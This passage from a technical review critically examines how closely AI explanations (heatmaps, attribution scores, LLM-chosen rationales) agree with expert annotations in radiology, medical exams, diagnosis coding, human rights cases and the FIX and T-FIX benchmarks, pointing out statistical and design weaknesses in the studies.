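Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped more with the outlines when the classifier was more confident. The rank correlation between confidence and overlap was 0.73 for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), based on only 11 cases, and 0.69 for fluid around the lungs. It was 0.29 with all ten conditions pooled. Saporta and colleagues suggested that heatmaps might be safer as a decision aid when the classifier makes a confident positive prediction.

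This correlation is weaker support than it seems. Unlike the main comparison, it included wrong predictions. A false alarm has no clinician's outline for the heatmap to overlap with, so the correlation may partly reflect that confident predictions are more often right. When scoring the full dataset, the researchers also blanked out the heatmap if the predicted probability was below a cutoff, which forces the IoU to zero. If the confidence analysis used those scores, the blanking produced some of the correlation.

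Chapagai and colleagues also point out that in networks like DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM is the positive part of a map whose values add up to the classifier's score, apart from a constant. The map shows how that score is distributed over the image, so it is not an independent check on the diagnosis. A confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does when the diagnosis is right.

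One study tested whether heatmaps could improve an error detector that already used the classifier's confidence. On X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, confidence alone separated correct from incorrect positive findings with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. Adding a measure of how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, and it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse on the Hanoi X-rays. A doctor deciding whether to believe a positive finding would learn more from the classifier's confidence than from whether the heatmap looks sensible, although neither is a strong guide.

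### When radiologists draw their own masks and judge the heatmaps

Overlap scores don't measure whether clinicians find a heatmap useful. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) measured overlap and also asked radiologists for their opinions. Distal myopathy is a group of genetic muscle diseases, and on MRI the affected muscle looks unusually bright because of fat or fluid. The paper's classifier combines a network that covers the whole image with one that responds to small patches. It was right 94.8% of the time.

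A senior radiologist marked the diseased muscle on only five images, and seven less experienced radiologists, with one to nine years of practice, marked the same five. The table shows the heatmap's mass accuracy, the share of its heat that fell inside each mask.

| Image | Senior radiologist's mask | Lowest of the other seven | Highest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
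| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The average against the senior radiologist's masks was 0.30, but it drops to 0.17 without the fifth image. On that image, the same heatmap scored 0.84 against one radiologist's mask and zero against another's. With so few images and so much disagreement among the radiologists, the average is a very rough estimate.

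The heatmap did surprisingly well on rank accuracy, the share of the hottest pixels that fall inside the mask. It averaged 0.39, higher than five of the seven radiologists, when scored against the senior radiologist's mask. The researchers took this as a sign that the heatmap found the most important spots better than most of the radiologists did. A simpler explanation is that the radiologists drew plain masks, which don't rank pixels. One radiologist had 97% of the marked area inside the senior radiologist's mask but a rank accuracy of only 0.25, as one would expect from someone who correctly marked a small part of the diseased muscle.

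The radiologists complained that the heatmaps highlighted areas outside the muscle and areas that were too broad, and they found some maps incomplete. None of the seven agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant areas. They also complained about stray highlights in the fifth heatmap, despite its high overlap, but gave it some praise for separating healthy from diseased muscle. Despite the model's high accuracy, five radiologists said they distrusted it and the other two leaned towards distrust.

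Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They blurred each image in steps of 10%, once starting with the hottest pixels and once with the coldest, and averaged the difference in predicted probability between the two orders. A faithful heatmap should give a clearly positive result, because blurring the hottest pixels first should lower the probability more. On the muscle images the average was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Individual images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the order of blurring sometimes mattered a lot, but not consistently in the expected direction. The heatmaps did poorly on both plausibility and faithfulness, though blurring may be a bad way to remove the relevant information from an MRI.

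### The lung CT study with a very high score

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports far better agreement, with a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and radiologists' lesion masks and a hit rate of 0.91. In the chest X-ray benchmark, radiologists' best average IoU was also 0.72, for enlarged hearts, which are usually much larger than lung tumors.

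CT shows tumors more clearly than X-rays do, so some improvement is believable. But the software shrank each CT image to 128 by 128 pixels. If the image spans about 35 cm, a 10 mm nodule is less than four pixels wide, and a heatmap would have to be very sharp to match its outline.

The study also averages its scores over all 912 images (38 from each of 24 patients), which is puzzling because half of them belong to the non-cancer class and presumably have no tumor to outline. It reports that the heatmap missed or barely highlighted the lesion in only three to five cases. A hit rate of 0.91 means that the hottest point was outside the lesion in about 9% of cases, so in most of those the heatmap must have highlighted the lesion less strongly than another area. The description of the evaluation doesn't specify the cutoff for the hot area or whether the radiologists drew their masks before they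 saw the heatmaps.

Nady and colleagues also claim that the heatmaps made radiologists more accurate. Three radiologists read the 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors to one), and reading time fell by about 25%.

The design can't show that the heatmaps caused the improvement. Everyone saw the plain images first, so the second reading benefited from practice and memory of the cases, and second readings are usually faster anyway. Readers could also have guessed the classifier's answer from the heatmaps. The classifier made only seven errors on these images, so a radiologist who always followed it would have scored above 99%.

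A fairer experiment would randomize the order of the two readings and leave several weeks between them. It would also include a condition in which radiologists see the classifier's answer without a heatmap, to separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of a second opinion. Twenty-four patients are also too few to support a general claim about radiologists' accuracy, however many images each contributes.

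### Models that draw boxes around their evidence

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can state where a finding is without any attribution method. According to *MedGround* (2026), medical vision-language models may describe findings fluently without reliably locating them. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests such models on nine of the ten conditions in the chest X-ray benchmark and compares them with Grad-CAM and the radiologists' marks. On retinal scans, as described earlier, the best model reached about three quarters of the agreement between two human readings.

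These scores measure something different from a heatmap's overlap, because Grad-CAM calculates a map from the numbers inside the classifier, while a vision-language model generates a box's coordinates as another answer. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026), for example, first asks the model for a box around the object in the question and then asks the question in a separate prompt. If the second prompt includes the full image, the answer may not depend on the area in the box, but if it includes only the cropped area, the model can't use the rest of the image to answer.

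Formatting also affects the score. When a reply contains no readable coordinates, the study assigns an empty box and includes it in the average. This is sensible for judging how a model would work in a hospital, but a low score may come from badly formatted replies as well as misplaced boxes.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, applied Grad-CAM to four breast cancer detectors and compared the heatmaps with outlines that two radiologists had agreed on. For each mammogram, they chose the cutoff that gave the best overlap with the outline. This favors the heatmaps, since a hospital would have no outline to tune the cutoff to. Even so, the median Dice score ranged from 0.04 to 0.38, depending on the detector. A Dice score of 0.38 corresponds to an IoU of 0.23.

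| Study | What experts marked | Cutoff for the hot area | Cases scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saporta and colleagues | Ten conditions on chest X-rays | Otsu's method | Conditions the classifier detected | IoU 26.6% below radiologists' |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Findings on the Stanford X-rays | None needed | All 827 outlined findings | Hit rate 0.54 (DenseNet-121) |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | Diseased muscle on MRI | None needed | Five images | Mass accuracy 0.30 |
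| Nady and colleagues | Lung lesions on CT | Not given | 912 images, half non-cancer | IoU 0.72, hit rate 0.91 |
| Pertuz and colleagues | Breast lesions on mammograms | Best fit to each outline | 370 outlines | Median Dice 0.04 to 0.38 |

The lesions in this table differ in size and sharpness, and each row uses different classifiers, so the table doesn't show that heatmaps work better on lungs than on breasts. Scores with the same name can also be calculated differently. In the chest X-ray benchmark, "mIoU" is the average IoU across images, while *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* merges all predicted boxes into one mask and averages over five thresholds.

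The choice of cases alone can change the result. Chapagai and colleagues found a hit rate of 54.1% for DenseNet-121 when they scored all outlined findings from Stanford, and 68.7% when they kept only the findings that the classifier had detected. For their other classifier, a vision transformer, the same restriction lowered the hit rate from 36.8% to 15.1%.

The hit rate also varies by hospital and condition. DenseNet-121's was 48.7% on X-rays from the NIH and 32.7% on those from Hanoi. It was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. An average over conditions therefore depends on how many patients have each one.

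### Two explanations for a low score

When a heatmap misses the lesion, the classifier may have relied on something else, or it may have relied on the lesion and the heatmap failed to show it. Saporta and colleagues call the second case a "nightmare scenario" because a hospital could reject a good classifier because of a bad heatmap. Both faults can also occur together. Overlap is low in all of these cases, so Saporta's team concluded that they could not tell whether their classifiers or their heatmaps were at fault.

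A mismatch between a heatmap and clinicians' marks does sometimes seem to reveal a flaw in the classifier. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), heatmaps from four methods all highlighted a chest tube on an X-ray that the classifier had wrongly labeled as showing pneumothorax. Doctors treat pneumothorax with these tubes, so a tube is an obvious shortcut for the classifier, and the agreement among methods makes this explanation more convincing. The overlap score alone would not reveal the shortcut, because it would have been just as low if the heatmaps had highlighted an empty corner.

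Pertuz and colleagues also attributed the mismatch to the classifier. Of their four detectors, the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.69, had the heatmaps that overlapped least with the lesions. They suggested that it may have used subtle information from large areas of the breast. That is possible, but their evidence was the Grad-CAM maps, and they didn't cover the lesions to see whether the predictions changed.

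*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* gives some reason to doubt that heatmaps show what the classifier relies on. In its covering test, described earlier, changes in the classifier's score correlated only weakly with a heatmap from a gradient-weighted method of the Grad-CAM type. The rank correlation was 0.20 for DenseNet-121 and 0.14 for ResNet-50, another common design. Covering squares is also an imperfect test, but with correlations this low, a heatmap that misses the lesion is weak evidence that the classifier ignored it.

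## How closely do models and experts agree on which parts of a text matter?

Text avoids some of the problems of image heatmaps. Sentences have clear boundaries, so a highlight can't be off by a few pixels, and researchers can delete a sentence without leaving a grey square in its place. Experts and language models can also label the same sentences under identical instructions. But measured agreement is often modest, and it is no easier to interpret than agreement on heatmaps.

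### Physician trainees and language models on exam cases

In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models and physicians in training treat the same sentences as relevant. They drew 2,000 multiple-choice questions from four medical exam sets. Each question included a patient description, typically about 20 sentences on symptoms, test results, history and medication. Thirty-six trainees, mostly senior medical students, chose an answer and then labeled every sentence as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant.

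The researchers kept a trainee's labels only if the trainee answered correctly, which excluded more than half of the 6,224 responses. They also dropped questions in which every sentence was highly relevant. This left 1,300 questions, each with labels from one to three trainees.

To merge the labels, they scored "high" as 1, "low" as 0.5 and "irrelevant" as 0, and treated a sentence as highly relevant if its average was above 0.66. They call this a majority vote, but one "high" and two "low" labels average 0.67, so a sentence can count as highly relevant even when two of three trainees thought it inessential.

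For three open models, the relevance labels came from ContextCite, an attribution method that gives each whole sentence a numerical score. The trainees had labeled sentences by category, so the researchers converted the scores into categories. If the trainees marked k sentences of a case as relevant, the researchers labeled the k sentences with the highest scores "highly relevant" for the model. For GPT-4o, they instead gave the model the trainees' instructions three times and took the majority label for each sentence. All four models are now well behind the best available.

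Agreement on the highly relevant sentences was 65.9% for Llama-70B, 56.2% for Qwen-14B, 47.7% for GPT-4o and 44.9% for Qwen-72B.

These percentages are hard to judge without knowing what random selection would score. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) used a similar rule to compare a model's highest-scoring paragraphs with those lawyers had marked. Under that rule, paragraphs picked at random scored 28% to 39%, depending on the data.

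The chance level may be even higher for MedPAIR. In the paper's worked example, the trainees rated one sentence highly relevant (a 29-year-old woman has had low back pain for five days), two of low relevance and one irrelevant. The matching procedure still assigned Llama-70B three highly relevant sentences, so k seems to include the sentences of low relevance. Three sentences picked at random from those four would include the trainees' only highly relevant one 75% of the time.

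Sentence position may also contribute to the agreement, as position does in chest X-rays. The trainees, GPT-4o and ContextCite all rated sentences at the start of a case highest, so a rule that always picked the opening sentences might agree with the trainees fairly well.

Agreement also depended little on whether a model answered correctly. In the easiest exam set, Llama-70B answered 77.9% of questions correctly and agreed with the trainees on 70.7% of highly relevant sentences. On the hardest set, MedXpertQA, which offers ten options per question, it answered 14.9% correctly, but its agreement was still 69.3%. Most of its scores on that set therefore describe what contributed to a wrong answer, even though the trainees' labels all come from correct answers.

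Experts wouldn't agree perfectly on such labels either. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, clinicians checked existing relevance labels for sentences in hospital notes and accepted about 77% of them. A second reviewer then accepted about 85% of the clinicians' versions. The task was different. Reviewers may also accept labels they would not have chosen themselves, so independent annotators could agree less often.

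### Deleting the sentences that trainees considered unimportant

Hao and colleagues then deleted every sentence that the trainees had not rated highly relevant and asked the models the same questions again. Accuracy usually rose. GPT-4o improved from 68.5% to 78.7% on questions from the journal *JAMA* and from 16.4% to 41.2% on MedXpertQA. Only Qwen-14B got worse on any exam set, falling from 69.8% to 66.3% on the easiest one.

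The trainees had all answered correctly, so their selection may have removed details that pointed to the wrong options. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's improvement, because cases shortened using the open models' scores also helped it. On MedXpertQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 24.8 percentage points with the trainees' selection, 24.6 with Qwen-72B's and 22.4 with Llama-70B's. Llama-70B agreed with the trainees much more than Qwen-72B did, but its selections helped GPT-4o less on all four exam sets.

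The *MedPAIR* project page describes a later analysis of 933 questions that uses a paired statistical test and counts unanswered questions as wrong. This is a sounder way to compare the full and shortened cases because every condition is scored on the same number of questions.

Some answers went from right to wrong when the cases were shortened. Hao and colleagues treat these as a sign that the model had relied on information that a person would consider irrelevant, and measure them with the Spurious Rate:

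Spurious Rate = (questions right with the full case but wrong with the shortened case) ÷ (questions right with the full case)

The reported rates range from 1.6% to 18.5%, depending on the model and the exam set. But these figures seem to be shares of all questions, not just those the model first got right. GPT-4o, for example, answered 52 of the 318 MedXpertQA questions correctly and has a reported rate of 4.1%. That matches 13 of 318 but no whole number out of 52, since two would be 3.8% and three would be 5.8%. If 13 answers did change, the formula gives 13/52, or 25%. Recalculated this way, the rates range from about 2% to 47%.

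The table shows averages over all 1,300 questions, calculated from the results for the four exam sets.

| Model | Agreement with trainees | Accuracy, full case | Accuracy, shortened case | Spurious Rate, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 65.9% | 44.5% | 59.9% | 16% |
| Qwen-14B | 56.2% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | 60.7% | 73.0% | 8% |
| Qwen-72B | 44.9% | 53.1% | 61.5% | 12% |

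Here the two models with the highest agreement also have the highest Spurious Rates. This suggests that agreement and the Spurious Rate don't both measure whether a model uses the same information as the trainees, because models with higher agreement should then have lower Spurious Rates.

Guessing may explain part of this, because those two models were also the least accurate on the full cases. A model that guesses among ten options gets 10% of the questions right. If it guesses again after the deletion, it gets 90% of those wrong, so its Spurious Rate is 90% even though it used nothing in the case. Asking the same questions twice without deleting anything would show how many answers change anyway.

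Some of the deleted sentences were also relevant. The trainees were told to assign low relevance to details that help rule out other diagnoses. A model that reached its answer by elimination, as doctors often do, could fail to reach it without those details and would then be counted as relying on spurious information.

A low Spurious Rate is just as ambiguous. Hao and colleagues suggest that a model that is right both times relies on the same information as a person, but the second answer shows only that the trainees' sentences were enough when the model had nothing else. Suppose a case mentions wheezing, which the trainees mark as highly relevant, and an inhaler in a medication list, which they mark as irrelevant. A model could diagnose asthma from the inhaler when it sees the full case and from the wheezing when the inhaler is removed. This would not add to the Spurious Rate, even though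 the model had used a sentence that the trainees dismissed.

This experiment tests sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. A test of comprehensiveness would delete the highly relevant sentences and keep the rest. If the model still diagnosed asthma, the wheezing could not have been necessary for that diagnosis.

In the back pain example, even a person probably couldn't answer from the highly relevant sentences alone, though the experiment assumes they could. The only such sentence in the printed example gives the patient's age, sex and five-day history of low back pain, which can't be enough to choose among ten specific problems of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine.

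### Self-reported relevance and attribution scores

MedPAIR's agreement figures combine two kinds of explanation. ContextCite tries, imperfectly, to identify the sentences that influenced a model's answer. GPT-4o generates its labels as it would any other answer, much as vision-language models draw boxes around a finding. It could label the sentences as a textbook would and still have picked its answer for some other reason. A difference between GPT-4o and Llama-70B could therefore come from the models or from how their labels were obtained.

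To separate the two, researchers have to apply both methods to the same models. They have done this with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral on two tasks: judging whether texts in English, Danish and Italian are positive or negative, and detecting forced labour. The models themselves chose one set of rationales from the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the output score back through the network to the input words, produced a second set.

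The models' own rationales matched human annotations more closely than the attribution scores did, but the two were about equally faithful. One plausible reason is that language models learn from human writing which words people would give as reasons. A model can cite "wonderful" as the reason for calling a review positive because a person would, whether or not the word determined its answer.

### Finding evidence for diagnosis codes

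After a hospital stay, staff assign the patient's record codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which affect how much the hospital can charge. Code I10, for example, means high blood pressure with no identified cause. There are thousands of codes, and records can run to about 2,000 words, so a human coder checking a model's suggested code needs an explanation that points to the supporting passage.

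*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined MDACE, a collection of records from 302 hospital admissions in which professional coders had marked the evidence for each code. One team marked enough evidence to justify the code, and the other marked all the evidence it found. The second team's evidence should include the first team's, but it did so for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same documents.

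They then tested two versions of a coding model on 61 discharge summaries. One version had learned from the coders' evidence as well as from the codes, and the other from the codes alone. An attribution method that combines attention weights (numbers inside the model that control how much each word feeds into a calculation) with gradients picked out the evidence. The researchers sorted the results by how closely they matched:

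| Match | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact | The model's evidence is identical to the coder's |
| Proximate | Every marked passage shares a token with the model's evidence, and any extra tokens lie within 10 tokens |
| Partial | There is some overlap, but the model misses a passage or highlights something further away |
| None | No token is in the same place |
| Empty | No token scores high enough to count as evidence |

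The version trained on evidence shared at least one token with the coder's marks in about 80% of cases. This standard is lenient, since a single fragment such as "pirin" from "aspirin" counts as a match, but it may suit a tool that only has to guide a coder to the right passage.

Many of the mismatches were not really errors either. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the wording wherever the model's evidence did not overlap with the coder's. They judged the meaning to be the same in 46% of these cases for the version trained on evidence and 53% for the other. For instance, a model might highlight "hypertension" in one paragraph when the coder had marked it in another. Counting these cases as matches would raise the 80% to nearly 90%, although medical experts reading the words in context might have judged some of them differently.

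High overlap did not mean that the model had assigned the right code, because the evaluation covered every code that the human coders had assigned, including those the model missed. The version trained on evidence predicted only 374 of these 586 codes, so over a third of its explanations were for codes it had not assigned. A convincing highlight could mislead a coder when the model assigns a wrong code, but the evaluation left out those cases because there was no human evidence to compare them with.

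The models sometimes highlighted drugs, such as the antiviral acyclovir for shingles. Beckh and colleagues point out that a drug can treat several conditions and that one given after the diagnosis doesn't explain it. But the drug still helps predict which code a hospital will assign, so a model trained to predict codes is likely to use it. The highlight may be faithful to how the model made its prediction, even though a coder would not cite the drug as evidence.

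Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, had medical professionals annotate 150 newer records, including medications and other indirect evidence. They marked about 36 passages per record, compared with 14 in MDACE, and the passages were more than twice as long on average. A model that highlights the drug acyclovir could therefore match these annotations but be marked wrong under MDACE.

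Li and colleagues measured faithfulness as well as plausibility. They reran three coding models on only the 200 tokens in each record with the highest attention weights. These tokens were just 11–16% of the text, but one model, PLM-ICD, lost only 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. The selected words were therefore enough for most of its correct predictions. Removing them and keeping the rest reduced PLM-ICD's performance less than that of one of the other models, probably because records repeat information and PLM-ICD could find it elsewhere.

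These rationales hardly matched the experts' annotations. The table compares them with passages chosen by language models and with the results of entity linking, which connects medical terms in the text to standard codes. The first score requires whole passages to match exactly. The second compares individual tokens and ignores their position.

| Source of the rationale | F1, whole passages | F1, tokens in any position |
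|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.6% | 35.0% |
| Entity linking | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| PLM-ICD, top 200 tokens | 0.5% | 8.8% |

PLM-ICD's low score is partly due to the length of its highlights. The experts marked about 13 tokens per code. If a model highlights 200 tokens for each code and includes all 13, its F1 is 2 × 13 ÷ (200 + 13), or 12%. PLM-ICD's 8.8% looks much better against that limit. Highlight length also helps explain why Beckh and colleagues reported high overlap for models of the same family, since they chose evidence with a threshold on the attribution scores and counted a single shared token as overlap.

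Gemini's rationales have a more basic limitation as explanations. Li and colleagues gave Gemini a code already assigned to a record and asked it to find the supporting passages. Its score shows that it can find evidence that experts accept, which would be useful to a human coder. But the passages don't explain PLM-ICD's prediction, because Gemini had no part in it, or show how Gemini would have chosen the code itself.

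### Training on rationales from a language model

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of using Gemini's rationales as training data, since expert annotations are too expensive to collect for thousands of records.

The first kept PLM-ICD and added a second training goal, which rewarded attention weight on the passages Gemini chose. Token F1 against the experts rose only from 12.2% to 13.2%, with 50 tokens selected per rationale. Coding performance barely changed.

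The second approach replaced the coding model with one that searches the record for passages and labels each with a code, so it assigns a code only when it has found evidence for it. F1 for whole passages rose from 4.1% with the PLM-ICD baseline to 26.5%, above Gemini's 18.2% on the same records. Token F1 rose from 12.0% to 27.0%, still below Gemini's 31.4%. Averaged over the four measures of agreement, the relative improvement was 363%, which overstates the gain because the baseline was so low.

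The trade-off was worse coding, mainly of the less common codes. F1 averaged equally over the 50 codes fell from 61.1% to 53.5%, a relative loss of about 12%. F1 calculated over all code assignments together, which gives common codes more weight, fell only from 68.2% to 67.8%.

The second model links evidence and answer more closely than PLM-ICD does, because it assigns a code only when it highlights a passage. But words elsewhere in the record can still influence whether it labels the passage, so a highlight on "atrial fibrillation" doesn't prove that those two words were decisive. The faithfulness tests covered models trained without rationales, so they can't show whether either kind of training made the explanations more faithful.

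When Li and colleagues added a few expert-annotated records to Gemini's instructions, its exact token F1 for high blood pressure rose from 27.0% to 53.8%, and its scores improved on all five codes tested. The patients and codes were the same, but the examples showed Gemini more of what these annotators tend to mark, such as how much of a sentence to include.

### Lawyers and human rights cases

Legal judgments are a harder test because lawyers usually need a sequence of facts rather than a single phrase. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.77. They then used two methods to extract rationales from the cases.

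The first method, MaRC, searches for a short selection of text that preserves the prediction when kept and weakens it when removed. The second, ISR, tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the fragments whose removal changes the prediction most. The researchers scored both on a scale that compares the effect of the rationale with the effect of blanking out the entire text. Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

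| | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases in which the lawyer rejected the rationale on both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |

The last column comes from a lawyer who saw only the extracted text of ten cases and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to establish one. For comparison, a second lawyer had selected passages from the same cases, mostly whole paragraphs or long parts of them. The first lawyer found these passages far more sufficient than the extracted text.

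The lawyer mainly complained that the rationales made no sense. They included fragments such as "stated that, based" and pieces of dates. In a case about a flat in Moscow, more than half of ISR's 25 fragments spanned a paragraph number, for example "agreement . 7 . on". The classifier may respond to the layout of the document, or removing these fragments may lower its confidence only because the resulting text looks unusual, like an X-ray with a grey square in it.

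Part of the disagreement therefore comes from fragments that are hard to read. A fragment can come from the paragraph a lawyer would cite and still be useless because it stops before the verb. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* avoided this problem by adding up the model's input scores within each paragraph and comparing whole paragraphs. But better formatting probably won't remove the disagreement. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that earlier rationales matched a lawyer's annotations poorly and that agreement stayed low even after adversarial training, though two lawyers may not agree well either.

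The faithfulness scores are also somewhat suspect, because each method was partly scored on what it had optimized. MaRC searches for text that scores well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and ISR searches for text whose removal has a large effect. MaRC also selected more text than the second lawyer did (5,183 tokens against 3,959), and longer rationales tend to score better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. When Namazov and colleagues controlled for length by removing the same share of text for each method and retraining the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, and simple attention weights did better than both.

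With ten cases and one lawyer as judge, the study can't give a reliable rejection rate. The annotation alone cost thousands of euros, so the researchers tried three language models as substitutes for the lawyer. Llama 3.1 did best, with a kappa of 0.40 on whether a rationale was sufficient and an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The models don't yet reproduce the lawyer's verdicts on sets of fragments well enough to be a cheaper replacement.

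## Can a list of expert criteria replace annotation case by case?

The lawyers' annotations of human rights cases cost thousands of euros, and they can't be used to score explanations of other cases. A cheaper approach is to ask experts once what matters for a task, write their answers as a list of criteria, and score every new explanation against it. Two related benchmarks do this, one for groups of pixels or words and one for written explanations. Scoring becomes cheap enough to repeat for each new model, but the results depend heavily on how the criteria are worded and which language model applies them.

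### FIX: scoring groups of pixels and words

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues argue in *The FIX Benchmark* (2024) that single pixels and words mean little to experts, who think in larger units. A surgeon deciding where to cut during a gallbladder removal looks for organs, so a useful explanation would refer to organs too. FIX tests whether software can find such units in six tasks: two in cosmology, two in psychology (judging the politeness and emotion of online comments) and two in medicine.

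A function called ExpertAlign rates each group of features from 0 to 1. For the surgery images, where surgeons had outlined the organs, the rating is the group's best IoU with any outlined organ. According to the research team's blog, DebugML, such annotations exist for only two of the six tasks. For the other four, experts helped write a formula that rates a group without any annotation. Even the chest X-ray outlines came from a pretrained model rather than experts, because the team found no dataset with both diagnoses and outlined anatomy.

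To combine the ratings, each feature (a pixel or a word, for example) first gets the average rating of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. Then:

FIXScore = (sum of these averages over all features) ÷ (number of features)

Suppose an image has 100 squares. Group A covers 20 of them and has a rating of 0.8. Group B also covers 20, including 10 of A's, and has a rating of 0.4. The 10 squares only in A get 0.8, the 10 in both get the average, 0.6, the 10 only in B get 0.4, and the other 70 get 0. FIXScore is (8 + 6 + 4)/100 = 0.18. Adding a highly rated group that covers some of the other 70 squares would raise the score, so FIXScore rewards coverage.

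The mass maps task shows how a formula can stand in for annotation. Mass maps show the distribution of matter across the sky, and the task is to estimate how much matter the universe contains and how clumpy it is. Cosmologists look for voids, which are large regions with little matter, and clusters, which are small dense ones. A pixel counts as void if its value is below 0, and as cluster if its value is more than three times the map's standard deviation. Ideally, a group contains only one kind. Write V and C for the shares of the group's pixels that are void and cluster, and v and c for the same shares rescaled to add up to 1:

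ExpertAlign = purity × (V + C)

purity = ½ × (2 + v log₂ v + c log₂ c)

If 60 of a group's 100 pixels are void and the other 40 are neither void nor cluster, purity is 1 and ExpertAlign is 0.6. If 30 are void and 30 are cluster, purity is 0.5 and ExpertAlign is 0.3. Jin and colleagues describe the purity of such an even mix as 0, but their published formula can't go below 0.5.

The table compares the best method on each task with two baselines that look for nothing in particular.

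| Task | Everything in one group | Random groups | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Mass maps | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Supernovae | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that common methods align poorly with expert knowledge. The supernova and emotion scores support this, although scores from different tasks aren't comparable. But on the surgery images, treating the whole image as one group beat every method that tried to find organs. The IoU between a whole image and an organ is the share of the image that the organ fills, so the largest outlined organ must fill about 46% of an average image. On mass maps, random pixels did almost as well as the best method. Purity can't exceed 1, so at least 55% of an average map must count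 as void or cluster, and almost any group will contain plenty of one or both. A respectable score on these two tasks therefore doesn't show that a method found anything an expert would recognize.

FIX also doesn't evaluate explanations of particular answers. One of its methods, Quickshift, groups similar neighboring pixels without using a classifier. An explanation could be built from these groups, but they aren't explanations themselves, so they can't be judged for faithfulness.

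### T-FIX: scoring written explanations

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to text. The March 2026 version keeps five of the FIX tasks, drops the chest X-rays, and adds predicting cardiac arrest and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

For each T-FIX task, OpenAI's o3 deep research, an AI tool that searches and summarizes literature, drafted a list of criteria with citations. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed, added and revised criteria until they were satisfied. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but people also tend to accept a competent-looking list, and experts starting from scratch might have written a different one. T-FIX takes the agreed criteria as the standard, whereas *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), a study of experts who evaluate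 business proposals, records both the scores they give and the criteria they report, because the two may differ.

The sepsis list has nine criteria. One is an age of 65 or over. Another is at least two signs of SIRS, a body-wide inflammatory response whose signs include a temperature above 38°C and a heart rate above 90. A language model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation against the list in four steps:

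1. It splits the explanation into claims that each express one fact, and merges restatements so that repetition earns nothing.
2. It filters out claims that the case data don't support or that don't help explain the answer. About 77% of claims pass, and the rest score 0.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims into a group and labels the group complete (worth 1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
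4. Each claim takes the highest score among its groups, and the final score is the average over all claims, including those it filtered out.

The third step exists because the experts objected to an earlier version that scored claims one at a time. A fever alone doesn't meet the SIRS criterion, but a fever and a fast heart rate together do, even if the explanation mentions them in separate sentences.

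Suppose a model predicts a high risk of sepsis and its explanation contains five claims:

| Claim | Treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 39.1°C. | Complete: with the next claim, it meets the SIRS criterion | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118. | Complete, for the same reason | 1 |
| The patient is elderly. | Partial: gives no age | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure is on the low side. | Partial: too vague for the low blood pressure criterion | 0.5 |
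| The patient looks distressed. | Filtered out: the record doesn't mention it | 0 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.6. The heart rate might also belong to a group with only a partial label for another criterion, shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure). It would still score 1, because each claim counts at its highest score.

### Scores by field, and their weak link with accuracy

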